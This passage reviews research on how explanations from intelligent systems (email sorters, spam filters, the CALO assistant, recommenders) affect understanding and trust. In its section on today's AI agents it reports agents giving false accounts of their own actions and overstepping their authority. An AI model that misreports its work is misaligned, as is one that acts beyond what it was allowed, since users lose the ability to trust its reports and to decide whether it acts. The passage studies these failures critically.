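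How much participants liked an explanation did not depend only on how well they understood it. Some enjoyed the chatty "Wow!", which the researchers had not intended as a feature. One of these participants chose the similarity explanation as a favourite because it "seemed the most accurate", although the rules came from a more accurate classifier. No participant praised the list of words that counted against the folder, and one wondered whether it meant words that were not in the message.

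*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), by Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami, reports a controlled study in which more than 200 people saw examples of what a system did, along with different types of automatically generated explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood it. Explanations of why the system had behaved as it did led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. People who were told why it had *not* done something else understood it less well, though they still did adequately on the test.

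A "why not" explanation takes more effort to understand. To see why Bob's message did not go to "sport", the user has to imagine a result that never occurred and then work out what prevented it. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a more recent study of loan decisions, also found that participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations that listed the features behind a decision. Twelve participants described rules as useful and easy to understand, while only six described counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read. Yet a user who wants to correct a misfiled message often needs the information that the counterfactual or the list of opposing words would provide.

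### Does the format matter, or the content?

The early email studies can't fully isolate the effect of explanation format, because the formats came from different algorithms. Pazzani's prototype and rules were different filters that could make different mistakes. Pazzani also cautions that a better display, such as one with coloured words, might have made the linear model more acceptable. In the Enron study, the learner that produced the rules was right 75 per cent of the time, and the one that produced the other explanations was right 60 per cent. Stumpf and colleagues found that accuracy did not predict participants' ratings, but with 13 people they could have missed a sizeable effect.

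*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with the same content in different formats. The system used Bayesian optimisation, which looks for good settings by trying some, modelling the results and choosing what to try next. In each task, the 213 participants had five attempts to produce a soft-boiled egg in a simulated egg cooker by adjusting settings such as altitude and the egg's mass. Everyone saw the system's recommended settings, and did some tasks with no explanation and others with a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. All three formats explained which settings to adjust and which to leave alone.

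Every format raised the success rate, reduced the number of attempts and improved comprehension and confidence, without making the task feel more demanding. The researchers found no difference between formats. This suggests that some of the differences in the email studies came from what the explanations contained. But people succeed at the egg task by following directions, and format may still matter when they have to decide whether the directions are wrong.

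Word lists have remained hard to interpret. One of the Enron participants called "day", "soon" and "listed" "incredibly arbitrary keywords". *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a classifier for fake reviews. Genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews, then prompted a language model to write explanations based on the cues these people used, such as whether a review describes a believable experience. In a comparison, 166 participants rated the written explanations higher than word highlighting for understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and help with decisions.

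The classifier may not use the cues that the explanations mention, in which case a higher trust rating would be a bad sign.

### What happened to people's corrections

Taking the employee's own filing as correct, the Enron participants disagreed with the classifier on 28 per cent of messages, rightly on 22 per cent and wrongly on 6 per cent. On another 22 per cent, both the participant and the classifier disagreed with the employee, which implies that participants corrected about half of the classifier's mistakes. Since everybody saw explanations, the study can't show whether people would have caught fewer mistakes without them. Some of the mistakes they missed may also have involved messages that only the employee knew where to file.

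With rule explanations, some participants got through fewer messages when the classifier was more accurate. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that the better an algorithm and its explanations are, the harder its mistakes may be to spot. The study had so few participants that this is more a hypothesis than a finding, but it would apply to any assistant that improves with use.

The participants made 331 criticisms and suggestions. Just over half concerned which words the classifier should consider, and 12 per cent concerned how much a word should count. Others involved things the algorithms could not represent, such as filing a reply with the message it answers, or giving weight to a message because it came from the company's chairman. The researchers judged that existing algorithms could use 27 per cent of the suggestions fairly directly, and another 24 per cent if they had a source of common-sense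 knowledge about which words belong together.

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) then tested whether the suggestions would have improved the classifier. They fed the participants' comments on words into a simple learner and measured its accuracy on 371 other messages from two of the folders. For comparison, they trained the same learner using only the participants' choices of folder.

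One method treated each comment as a constraint. The learner ignored any word a participant had rejected. If a participant had stressed a word, the learner had to give it a positive weight for that folder and treat it as a stronger sign than other words. With the comments on keyword explanations, average accuracy fell from about 64 to 59 per cent, and for one participant it fell from 65 to 30 per cent. Participants often proposed words the learner already relied on, such as "enron" for the Enron News folder, and some of the constraints forced other weights to poor values.

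The other method, user co-training, treated the participant's chosen words as a second classifier. For every unsorted message, the program computed

score for a folder = participant's words for that folder found in the message × learner's confidence in that folder

It picked the ten messages whose best folder beat the second-best by the widest margin, added them to the training data and trained the learner again. Average accuracy rose to about 77 per cent, and comments from 11 of the 13 participants produced a gain. The largest gains came where folder choices alone had worked badly. One participant's comments raised accuracy from 44 to 79 per cent, though another's lowered it from 65 to 51. The average gain from comments on similarity explanations was not statistically significant.

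The 77 per cent is only slightly better than the 76 per cent a program would have scored by filing every message in Personal, where 283 of the 371 test messages belonged. The comparison between methods is more informative, because the same comments made the learner worse under one method and better under the other. A user who has understood an explanation and given a sensible correction can therefore still end up with a worse assistant. The participants never saw any of these results, so the study does not show how people respond when their corrections take effect. Later work on explanatory debugging took up that question.

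### A spam filter in daily use

For *Awareness, Training and Trust in Interaction with Adaptive Spam Filters* (2009), Cramer, Evers and colleagues visited 43 people at two research organisations and watched them deal with their own email. Unlike students who sort someone else's mail for an hour, these participants had something to lose if the filter failed. Twelve used the trainable filter in the Thunderbird email program, 19 used a fixed set of rules on the mail server, and 12 used both. The researchers interviewed the participants and had them rate the filters on scales from 0 to 6.

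Participants' general attitude to using a spam filter averaged 5.69, but their trust in the filter averaged only 3.15. Trust was not related to how much freedom they gave the filter, which could label, move or delete suspected spam. Participants who gave it more freedom found it more useful and easier to use. Many chose how much freedom to give it based on how serious a mistake would be. For example, someone who received email from new clients could not risk losing a message. This fits Lee and See's point that trust guides reliance but does not determine it.

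Many participants had put a lot of effort into correcting their filters, and they told the interviewers that they trusted a filter more as they saw it improve. But in the questionnaires, people who had trained their filter did not report more trust in it than the others did, and they did not let it move or delete more mail. They did report more trust in the training process, with a median of 5 against 3.5 for the others. This comparison is shaky because the reported groups add up to 47 people in a study of 43. It also can't show whether training created the trust or people who already trusted the process were more willing to train.

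The observations revealed problems that a laboratory study would probably miss. Of the people with an active Thunderbird filter, 29 per cent didn't know that it was running, even though it marked messages with icons and warnings. Everyone with the server filter knew about it, since it put its classification in the subject line. Some people mistook the spam button for a delete button and so trained the filter with legitimate messages labelled as spam. One person knew that the filter could learn but not that it learned from examples, and wrote rules by hand for "Viagra" and "V-I-A-G-R-A".

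Even people who understood the buttons sometimes held back the most useful examples. When a spam message closely resembled legitimate mail, they left it unmarked so as "not to confuse the filter". But a learning algorithm gains most from such borderline cases, because they show where one category ends and the other begins. These users wrongly assumed that the examples would confuse the filter as they might confuse a person. Explaining a single decision would not have corrected this assumption, because the users needed to know how the filter learned.

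Such beliefs may be slow to change. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed non-technical users of an intelligent system at work for six weeks. According to Cramer and colleagues, the users corrected some early misconceptions, but the overall structure of their mental models stayed fairly stable.

### What the design controls and what it leaves out

Studying one algorithm with one kind of output gives researchers conditions that are hard to arrange in a working assistant. They know the right answer and how often the system gives it. They can also plant a fault and see whether people notice, as Pazzani did by reversing a fifth of the labels. When a mail filter misfiles a message, the cause lies in what it has learned, so explaining the learning at least addresses the source of the error.

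Chakraborty and colleagues describe three standard types of such evaluations. Application-grounded evaluations test the intended users in the real application, human-grounded ones test lay people on a simplified task, and functionally grounded ones use automatic measures without people. Apart from the field studies, the experiments here are human-grounded. Their participants mostly judged other people's mail or invented problems, with nothing of their own at risk.

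Trust gets little attention in the email experiments. Pazzani asked about willingness to use a filter, and in the Enron study the researchers classified only one of about 500 remarks as a statement of trust. Participants judged filters that had finished learning, so the experiments show how people read a learned rule but not how they respond when it changes.

A filter also has only a few possible outputs. A student who thinks a message is in the wrong folder can point to the right one and suggest a better word. With a larger assistant, the user first has to work out whether the learned rule caused the problem.

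## What changes when the learning is part of a complete assistant?

The Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes (CALO) was a prototype office assistant that learned from its user and also planned, searched and carried out tasks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it through its Personalized Assistant that Learns programme, and the research institute SRI International coordinated the work. SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, a short history of the project, describes a five-year, $150 million programme with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI later drew on the work to create Siri, which Apple bought in 2010.

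According to MIT Technology Review's *Software that learns from users* (2007), the project was meant to help computers understand what their users intend. Explanation was also one of the programme's goals, and DARPA's web page, *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, lists the ability to "explain what they are doing" alongside learning from experience and coping with surprises.

*Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of CALO, an assistant, buying a laptop for its user. CALO had to obtain three quotes, get a signature on an approval form and send an order to the purchasing department. People had written some of the procedures CALO followed for its tasks, and it had learned others partly or completely. If the wrong laptop arrived, the cause might be a learned procedure, but it might equally be an out-of-date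 quote or the specification the user had supplied.

### What CALO's users said about trust

Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, studied 14 SRI employees who had used CALO. Ten had used it for about two weeks and four for a day. Each then answered 40 interview questions about trusting and understanding it. The researchers grouped the answers into eight themes:

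- **Usability.** CALO was a complicated prototype, and users who struggled to operate it found it harder to trust.
- **Being ignored.** Some users gave CALO feedback and felt that it made no difference.
- **Context-sensitive questions.** What users wanted to ask depended on what CALO was doing at the time. They suggested 34 questions, 16 of which were variants of just four.
- **Granularity of feedback.** Users wanted to know what CALO was doing, but not all in the same detail.
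- **Transparency.** Asked what would build their trust, 71 per cent of users named transparency first.
- **Provenance.** Users wanted to know which sources CALO had used.
- **Managing expectations.** Users lost trust when CALO could do less than they had expected.
- **Autonomy and verification.** Users said they trusted CALO between 25 and 60 per cent of the time, mostly on condition that they could check its work.

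Users might complain about the usability of any unfinished program, but the feeling of being ignored is more specific to adaptive assistants. A user who corrects an assistant that is supposed to learn expects its next output to be different, which they wouldn't expect of an ordinary program. If the output isn't different, the user can't tell without an explanation whether the assistant failed to learn or learned something that didn't apply to the next task.

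The percentages come from very few people. The 71 per cent is ten people out of 14. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of a larger group of users, the share in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 88 per cent. Of the 34 questions, 18 were not variants of the four common ones, so the questions were also more varied than the headline result implies.

Interviews can't measure how often CALO was right, so it is hard to say whether trusting it 25 to 60 per cent of the time was too much or too little. The condition users attached may be more informative than the figure, because someone who checks every result relies on the assistant to do the work, but not to get it right.

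McGuinness and colleagues had already reported preliminary results from the ten people who used CALO for two weeks. These users ranged from an active developer of the system to someone who had never heard of the project, and most were wary of how opaque it was. They tried to verify results even when these looked reasonable, because they feared that CALO had used unsuitable information. So technical knowledge did not remove the wish for an explanation, since even a developer who understands every algorithm in an assistant can't tell from a wrong answer which one produced it.

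### How one error can damage trust in everything

When CALO gave a wrong answer, users tended to suspect a deep fault in its reasoning, but Glass and colleagues found that the cause was often only missing data. This mistake mattered because CALO used its reasoning for every task, so users who thought the reasoning was faulty had grounds to distrust everything it did. If they had known that one source was missing, they would have had grounds to distrust only the answers that needed that source.

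Suppose an assistant relies on an out-of-date calendar and proposes a meeting for a day when the user will be on a plane. If it shows only the proposal, the user may conclude that it can't handle schedules, and stop letting it order supplies as well. If it also links to the calendar, the user can see that the flight is missing and add it. The first proposal is still wrong, but linking to its source limits the loss of trust by helping the user find the error.

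A little arithmetic shows how easily blame can go astray. Suppose a meeting proposal depends on four parts: the calendar data, the learned preferences, the search for free slots and the program that sends the invitation. Each works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the result is right only if all four work. The result is then right about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). When it is wrong, the chance that the learned preferences failed is

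0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 27 per cent

A user who blames the learning for every bad result would be wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Adding more parts to the assistant would make errors more frequent and the learning even less likely to be the cause of each one.

System-wide trust theory, as Mehta and Rice describe it in *System Wide Trust*, holds that a failure in one component can lower people's trust in other, independent components of the same system. Distrust can also spread between separate programs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research on a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use unrelated ones. However, distrust sometimes stays with the part that failed when the parts look different and do different jobs. A chat window that presents every function in the same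 voice doesn't give users this cue that the parts are separate.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied what people chose to change after a failure. Twenty-six people each played six rounds of a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to send on the attack. Scores depended mostly on when players launched the defending aircraft. Launching them late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence adviser favoured launching them early and all at once. After a bad round, players often kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack instead, which made much less difference to the score.

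Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, but they inferred it from the players' moves, and a player who held aircraft back out of caution would have made the same change. Half of the players saw each adviser's confidence next to its recommendation. The analysis pools the two groups, so it doesn't show whether seeing the confidence helped anyone find the real cause.

Losing some trust in the whole assistant after one error can also be reasonable. An assistant that proposes a meeting without checking for missing data has a second fault, since it should have warned the user or asked. In a prototype, one visible fault is also decent evidence of others. CALO's users were wrong about the cause of particular errors, but they may still have been right to be wary of the system.

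The ten early users told McGuinness and colleagues that if they knew the sources, they could trust results with little or no further checking. That would save time whenever the source alone confirms the result, as the calendar does in the example. But showing sources also carries a risk, because a user who stops checking on seeing a familiar source would miss any wrong conclusion the assistant drew from it.

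### How ICEE answered "Why are you doing this?"

McGuinness and colleagues built an explanation system for CALO called the Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment (ICEE). It took its answers from records of what CALO was doing. A component called SPARK ran CALO's tasks. It kept track of the goals CALO was pursuing, the procedures it had chosen for them and the conditions for starting and stopping each one. Suppose CALO has its three quotes for the laptop and is waiting for the signature, a subtask called GetApproval, and the user wants to know why. ICEE works out an answer in these steps:

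1. The user selects the subtask and asks, "Why are you doing GetApproval?" A dispatcher identifies this as a question about a task and passes it to the part of ICEE that explains tasks.
2. A program called a wrapper takes a snapshot of SPARK. It looks up the current tasks, the procedure that led to each one and the conditions that held when the procedure started. It then repeats the search for whatever led to those procedures.
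3. The wrapper stores the results in a database, in a format that would suit other task managers as well. To explain a different assistant, developers would need to write only a new wrapper.
4. Another program turns the records into a justification with the structure of a proof. Its conclusion is that CALO is now carrying out GetApproval.
5. ICEE chooses a strategy for presenting part of the justification. The simplest is to name the larger task, which gives an answer such as "I am trying to buy a laptop, and GetApproval is one subgoal in the process."
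6. ICEE suggests follow-up questions, including why the subtask isn't finished, when it will be, and which sources CALO used for it.

The justification supports its conclusion in three ways. Relevance means that the subtask serves a goal the user already accepts, in this case buying the laptop. Applicability means that the conditions for starting the subtask were met, since the three quotes had arrived. Termination concerns the conditions for stopping, which have not been met because the form is still unsigned. A user who asks why CALO is seeking approval needs to know that the approval is part of buying the laptop, while a user who asks why nothing seems to be happening needs to know that the form is unsigned.

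Earlier explanation systems generally did not explain termination, because they focused on how a program reached a conclusion. An email sorter has finished by the time the user sees a message in a folder, but a purchase can take days, during which the user has to decide whether to wait, intervene or start again.

ICEE could also use information about procedures, including whether a person had written a procedure or CALO had learned it, and predictions about what CALO would do next. A companion paper, *A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems* (2007), sorts the questions users might ask and proposes alternative strategies for answering each type. If the first answer doesn't help, ICEE can give another, for example by describing the conditions for starting the task instead of naming the larger goal.

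CALO's explanations have an advantage over the reasoning traces of language models. They give the goals and conditions that SPARK used to run the tasks, so when they are accurate, they describe the real process. But a faithful explanation can still be uninformative. For example, "GetApproval is one subgoal in the process" doesn't help a user who wants to know whether CALO has learned the right approval procedure, or whether a cheap laptop needs approval at all.

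ICEE was weakest at explaining the learning. It could report where a procedure came from, but in 2007 McGuinness and colleagues still listed better support for learned procedures and explanations of conflicts and failures as work in progress. A user who got a wrong answer would most need those explanations to tell which part of the assistant was at fault.

### Would explanations have solved the problem?

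Glass and colleagues concluded that explanations could address most of the trust concerns users raised. This fits the complaints, since most of the eight themes involve users wanting to know what the assistant is doing, where it got its information and how much it can do. Explanations would do less for usability, and they would help users who felt ignored only if the assistant was actually using their feedback.

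The conclusion goes beyond the evidence if read as a prediction of how explanations would affect trust. The researchers did not compare users who received explanations with users who did not. Participants said what they thought would help, and people often predict their own reactions badly. The study also did not show whether users who received explanations would rely on CALO at the right times. An explanation that revealed a badly learned procedure ought to lower trust, and in a prototype that might happen often.

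The choice of participants adds to the doubt. All 14 worked for the institute that coordinated CALO, and several had built parts of it. They may have been more interested in how it worked, and more patient with its faults, than ordinary office staff would be. In the updated version of their paper, McGuinness and colleagues note that the ten early users knew in advance that they would be asked about trust and understanding. This could have made them more alert to unexplained actions. The team that conducted the interviews was also building the explanation system, and asking people what questions they might put to an assistant is likely to make them want answers.

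The team planned a follow-up evaluation that could have tested the prediction, but it doesn't seem to have been published. *Trustable Task Processing Systems* (Glass, McGuinness and colleagues, 2008), a journal article, presents the interviews and ICEE together, but its abstract mentions no new evaluation. Glass's doctoral thesis, *Explanation of adaptive systems* (2011), describes ICEE as a framework for explaining machine learning as well as tasks and logical deduction. The thesis focuses mainly on using explanations to improve the learning, and its abstract mentions no comparison between users with and without explanations.

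Such an experiment would have been hard to run on CALO. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, a retrospective on testing the project's time-management assistant, describes how hard it was to collect adequate data without a fully working system in everyday use. Pazzani could test an email filter by showing students its printed rules in a classroom exercise. To test explanations in CALO, the researchers would have needed an assistant that was reliable enough for people to use for weeks and whose errors had known causes.

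The study is therefore good evidence about what users of a complete assistant want to know, at least when they are technically minded, but weak evidence that telling them would lead them to trust the assistant appropriately.

### Isolated and embedded learning compared

The table below compares an email sorter with an assistant that uses learned preferences to arrange meetings and buy things.

| | Isolated learner | Embedded learning |
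|---|---|---|
| What can fail | What it learned, or the examples it learned from | Also the data, the plan, the search or the final action |
| Who gets the blame | The learner, usually rightly | Whichever part the user suspects, or the whole assistant |
| What must be explained | Why this message went to this folder | Also what is happening now, what it is for and which sources it used |
| How users can check | Read the message | Look up the source, repeat part of the task or inspect the result of the action |
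| What a wrong action costs | Usually a few seconds to move the message | Possibly money, or an email that nobody can take back |

Mistakes by a single-purpose tool can also be serious. A spam filter that deletes mail can permanently lose a client's message, and the users whom Cramer and colleagues observed considered such losses when deciding how much freedom to give their filters. Mistakes can do more harm when a system has more authority to act, and complete assistants usually have more of it because much of their purpose is to act for the user.

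The studies of single algorithms remain useful for the learned part of a larger assistant. If the user already knows that a learned preference caused a bad booking, it matters whether they can understand the rule, as it did for the participants in the Enron study. But if the cause was an outdated calendar, explaining the preference may lead the user to change one that was right, adding a second fault without fixing the first.

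Reports about today's AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out long tasks, suggest that the problems CALO's users asked about have persisted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. The largest category, at 15.4 per cent, was agents that kept running without making progress. Users with this problem needed to know what the agent was doing and when it would stop, which ICEE's users could ask about in 2007. An explanation of what the agent had learned would not help the Reddit users with this problem.

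Another 10.3 per cent of the descriptions concerned agents that gave false accounts of their own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. ICEE drew on records that the task manager kept as it worked, so although its records could be incomplete, it could not invent a completed step as a language model can. The user has to open the files to check, which uses up some of the time that delegating the task was supposed to save.

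Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of these failures. The failures users rated most serious were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. By contrast, people can see that an email sorter has misfiled a message if they open the folder. These ratings are opinions about short written scenarios, and nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering. The Reddit percentages are shares of complaints and don't show how often agents fail. How often a category appeared in the posts was almost uncorrelated with how many of the users who rated it had experienced it.

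Even a correct action can be unwelcome. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge both whether it should have acted and whether the result is right. Mittal and colleagues cite evidence that people often regret delegating a task when the agent oversteps its authority, even if they rate the outcome as a success. An accuracy score would count such a case in the assistant's favour, and so would the acceptance rates that researchers use for single recommendations, since the user has accepted a right answer.

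The timing of an explanation matters more when an action is hard to undo. A user can still move a message back after the sorter explains why it moved it, but when the assistant explains a payment after making it, the user has already lost the money and can only use the explanation next time. Asking for permission before every step doesn't solve this, because users also complain about agents that ask when they should have gone ahead.

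One compromise is to show the whole plan first. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used language-model agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills, in a simulated environment. The agent drew up a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users took part in planning and execution. The agents could work well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary during execution. But users easily misplaced their trust in plans that only seemed plausible. Seeing the plan first gives users a chance to stop a serious mistake, provided they can spot it in a plan that reads well.

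## Do explanations make people trust a system more?

When interviewers asked 14 CALO users what would build their trust, ten named transparency first. Researchers have used many simpler systems to test whether explanations raise the trust people report.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies in a meta-analysis. They searched three databases for work from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", and from 1,305 results kept those that reported the statistics they needed. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (0.194 in the paper's text), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Atf and Lewis describe this as "moderate" in the abstract but weak in the results section. Weak is more accurate, because their own threshold for a moderate correlation is 0.3 and differences in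 explainability account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

If the figure came from an experiment in which half of the participants received explanations, their average trust would be about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the other half's. In a random pair with one person from each half, the person who received explanations would report more trust about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect.

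The studies' results also varied, and according to the I² statistic, about 78 per cent of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The paper estimates the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which implies that most of them lie between roughly zero and 0.4. The average is therefore a poor guide to how explanations would affect trust in any particular assistant.

The pooled figure also can't show that explanations cause trust. Some researchers give explanations to a random half of their participants and compare the two halves, which tests for a cause. Others ask everyone to rate how explainable a system is and how much they trust it. People who like the system may rate it highly on both, even if explanations had no effect on them. Atf and Lewis report a single coefficient for all 90 studies. They also count 30 studies that measured trust with qualitative methods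 such as interviews, which don't readily yield a correlation.

### A correlation without an effect

One experiment shows how much these two kinds of evidence can differ. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions about short descriptions of imaginary people, with advice from a virtual agent. The advice was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. Each participant received one of seven types of explanation, or none. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, whereas the types in the early email studies came from algorithms of different accuracy. Participants then filled in a standard trust questionnaire and a new 30-item questionnaire about how explainable the agent was.

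| Explanation | Rated explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Importance of each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| Share of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |

No group trusted the agent significantly more than any other. The seven groups that received explanations had an average trust score of 62.7, slightly lower than the group that received none. But individuals who rated the agent as more explainable also tended to trust it more. That correlation was 0.56, far stronger than the one in the meta-analysis.

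There is reason to doubt Silva and colleagues' conclusion that the correlation confirms an explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy. Participants who saw no explanations scored the agent's explainability at 158 out of a possible 210, higher than those who saw probabilities did, even though many of the items were about "the explanations". Their ratings must have reflected something else, perhaps a general liking for the agent or a feeling that its answers made sense. Either would also raise their trust ratings and so produce a correlation.

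The experiment doesn't rule out a small effect. It had about 36 people per group, but reliably detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 per group. The researchers also told participants that a different agent advised them on each question, which may have kept trust from building up.

### Better understanding, but not clearly more trust

Explanations might raise trust by helping people understand a system. Cramer, Evers and colleagues tested this in *The effects of transparency on trust* (2008), using a program that learned people's taste in art from their ratings of works in the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. It recommended other works that shared properties with the ones they liked, such as the artist, period or theme. Sixty people used it to choose six works for a short talk about their interests in art. Twenty-two people saw only the recommendations. Another 19 could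 click a "why" link to see which properties a recommended work shared with works they had rated highly. The other 19 saw a percentage showing the program's confidence that they would be interested in a work.

The "why" explanations made people feel that they understood the program better, and among the 21 people whose interviews the researchers analysed, those with explanations described it more accurately. People with explanations also chose more of the recommended works, with a median of two out of six compared with one. But neither trust nor ratings of the program's competence differed significantly between the groups. Median trust was 4.7 out of 7 with explanations and 4.2 without (p = 0.22). The researchers also offered participants a free print and asked whether they wanted the program to suggest three or preferred to search a catalogue themselves. About half of each group chose the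 program.

A difference of half a point may be real, since a study with groups this small would often fail to detect it. But the researchers excluded anyone who had never opened the "why" link from the comparison, which may have favoured the explanations by removing less interested people from only one group.

The explanations also revealed the program's limits. Participants often liked a picture for its colours or because it reminded them of a family story, but the program could use only the museum's categories. An art expert found its criteria too simple, while other people didn't know what a "militia painting" was. Some saw one or two shared properties in an explanation and concluded that the program had no other information about the work. Cramer and colleagues suggest that discovering such limits may have cancelled out any gain in trust. They add that trust may matter less for art, because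 people can see at once whether they like a picture and a bad recommendation does little harm.

People who saw the percentages did not trust the program significantly more or less than people who saw no explanation (median trust was 3.8 and 4.2, respectively). The program was still learning, so most of the percentages stayed below 50 during the session, and some people trusted it less because of its uncertainty. One participant liked a work that scored 8 per cent and disliked one that scored 27 per cent.

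As with the virtual agent, people who thought they understood the program tended to trust it more. But among the 21 people whose interviews the researchers analysed, how well people thought they understood the program was unrelated to how well they actually understood it. A correlation between trust and self-reported understanding therefore doesn't show that knowing how a system works makes people trust it.

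### Explanations without content

If the feeling of having received a reason is enough, an explanation that contains no information should also raise trust. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 per cent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent if the only reason was "because I have to make copies".

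In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted this test to a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw explanations of how the app used these details to work out calories and nutrients.

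| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Participants who chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The two groups with explanations had the same median on most of the other trust questions. Eiband and colleagues report the results without significance tests because the groups were so small. A split as uneven as 0 out of 10 in one group and 4 out of 10 in the other would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

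However, the empty explanations had some content. In one, participants read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". This gives no information about the algorithm, but it promises a better outcome. All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to the promise rather than to the form of an explanation.

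Other studies have not reproduced the placebo effect. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert studied 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on a mathematics website that recommended exercises. One group saw no explanation, and another saw an empty one that said only that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The third saw a real explanation, which compared the exercise with the pupil's level, predicted how many attempts it would take and showed a chart of how many attempts similar pupils had needed. Pupils with the empty explanation did not differ significantly from pupils with none. Those with the real explanation rated the website's competence higher than the other two groups did, and also scored higher on a trust measure that combined several qualities.

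That measure included perceived transparency, which explanations could raise almost by definition. The real explanation made no significant difference to pupils' answers to a single question about whether they trusted the recommendations. So, depending on the questionnaire, a researcher could report from the same 37 pupils that explanations raised trust or that they did not.

A poor explanation can make people trust a system less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people who used an image classifier underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, whatever accuracy they had observed. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of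 them followed the AI when it came with explanations that the researchers had designed to sound plausible without being faithful. Participants in these studies seem to have judged what the explanations contained, contrary to what the copying-machine experiment would suggest.

### After a disappointing result

People may also trust a system more if they think it treats them fairly. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied this in a large online course whose learners graded each other's essays. An algorithm estimated how harsh and accurate each grader was, and adjusted the grades to compensate. The 103 learners in the study had graded their own essays, so Kizilcec knew what grades they expected. Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to see the grade alone, the grade with a short explanation of the adjustment, or the grade with both the explanation and their peers' original marks.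 The learners then answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Averaged over all learners, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.42), but its effect depended on whether the grade was a disappointment (p = 0.035). When learners saw only the grade, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did. When they also saw the explanation, the two groups trusted it about equally. When the original marks were added, disappointed learners again trusted it less than the others did.

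Kizilcec explains this with procedural justice theory, the idea that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure was fair. Learners read in the explanation that the algorithm corrected for harsh graders. Seeing the original marks as well may have drawn their attention back to the bad outcome, or may have confused them, since learners who saw the marks reported less understanding than those who saw only the explanation.

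With the explanation, though, trust was 0.70 points higher among disappointed learners and 0.48 points lower among the others, and both differences helped close the gap between the two groups. The second difference may be due to chance, but it accounts for about two-fifths of the change in the gap, so the explanation raised disappointed learners' trust by less than the closing of the gap suggests. A higher trust score could also reflect any of the four things learners were asked about: how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly.

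Explanations plausibly matter mostly after a surprise. Someone whose grade matches their expectations has little reason to read about the grading algorithm, just as a user whose email is in the right folders has little reason to ask how the sorter works. If so, an experiment that averages over surprising and unsurprising results will find a weak effect.

### People who did not want an explanation

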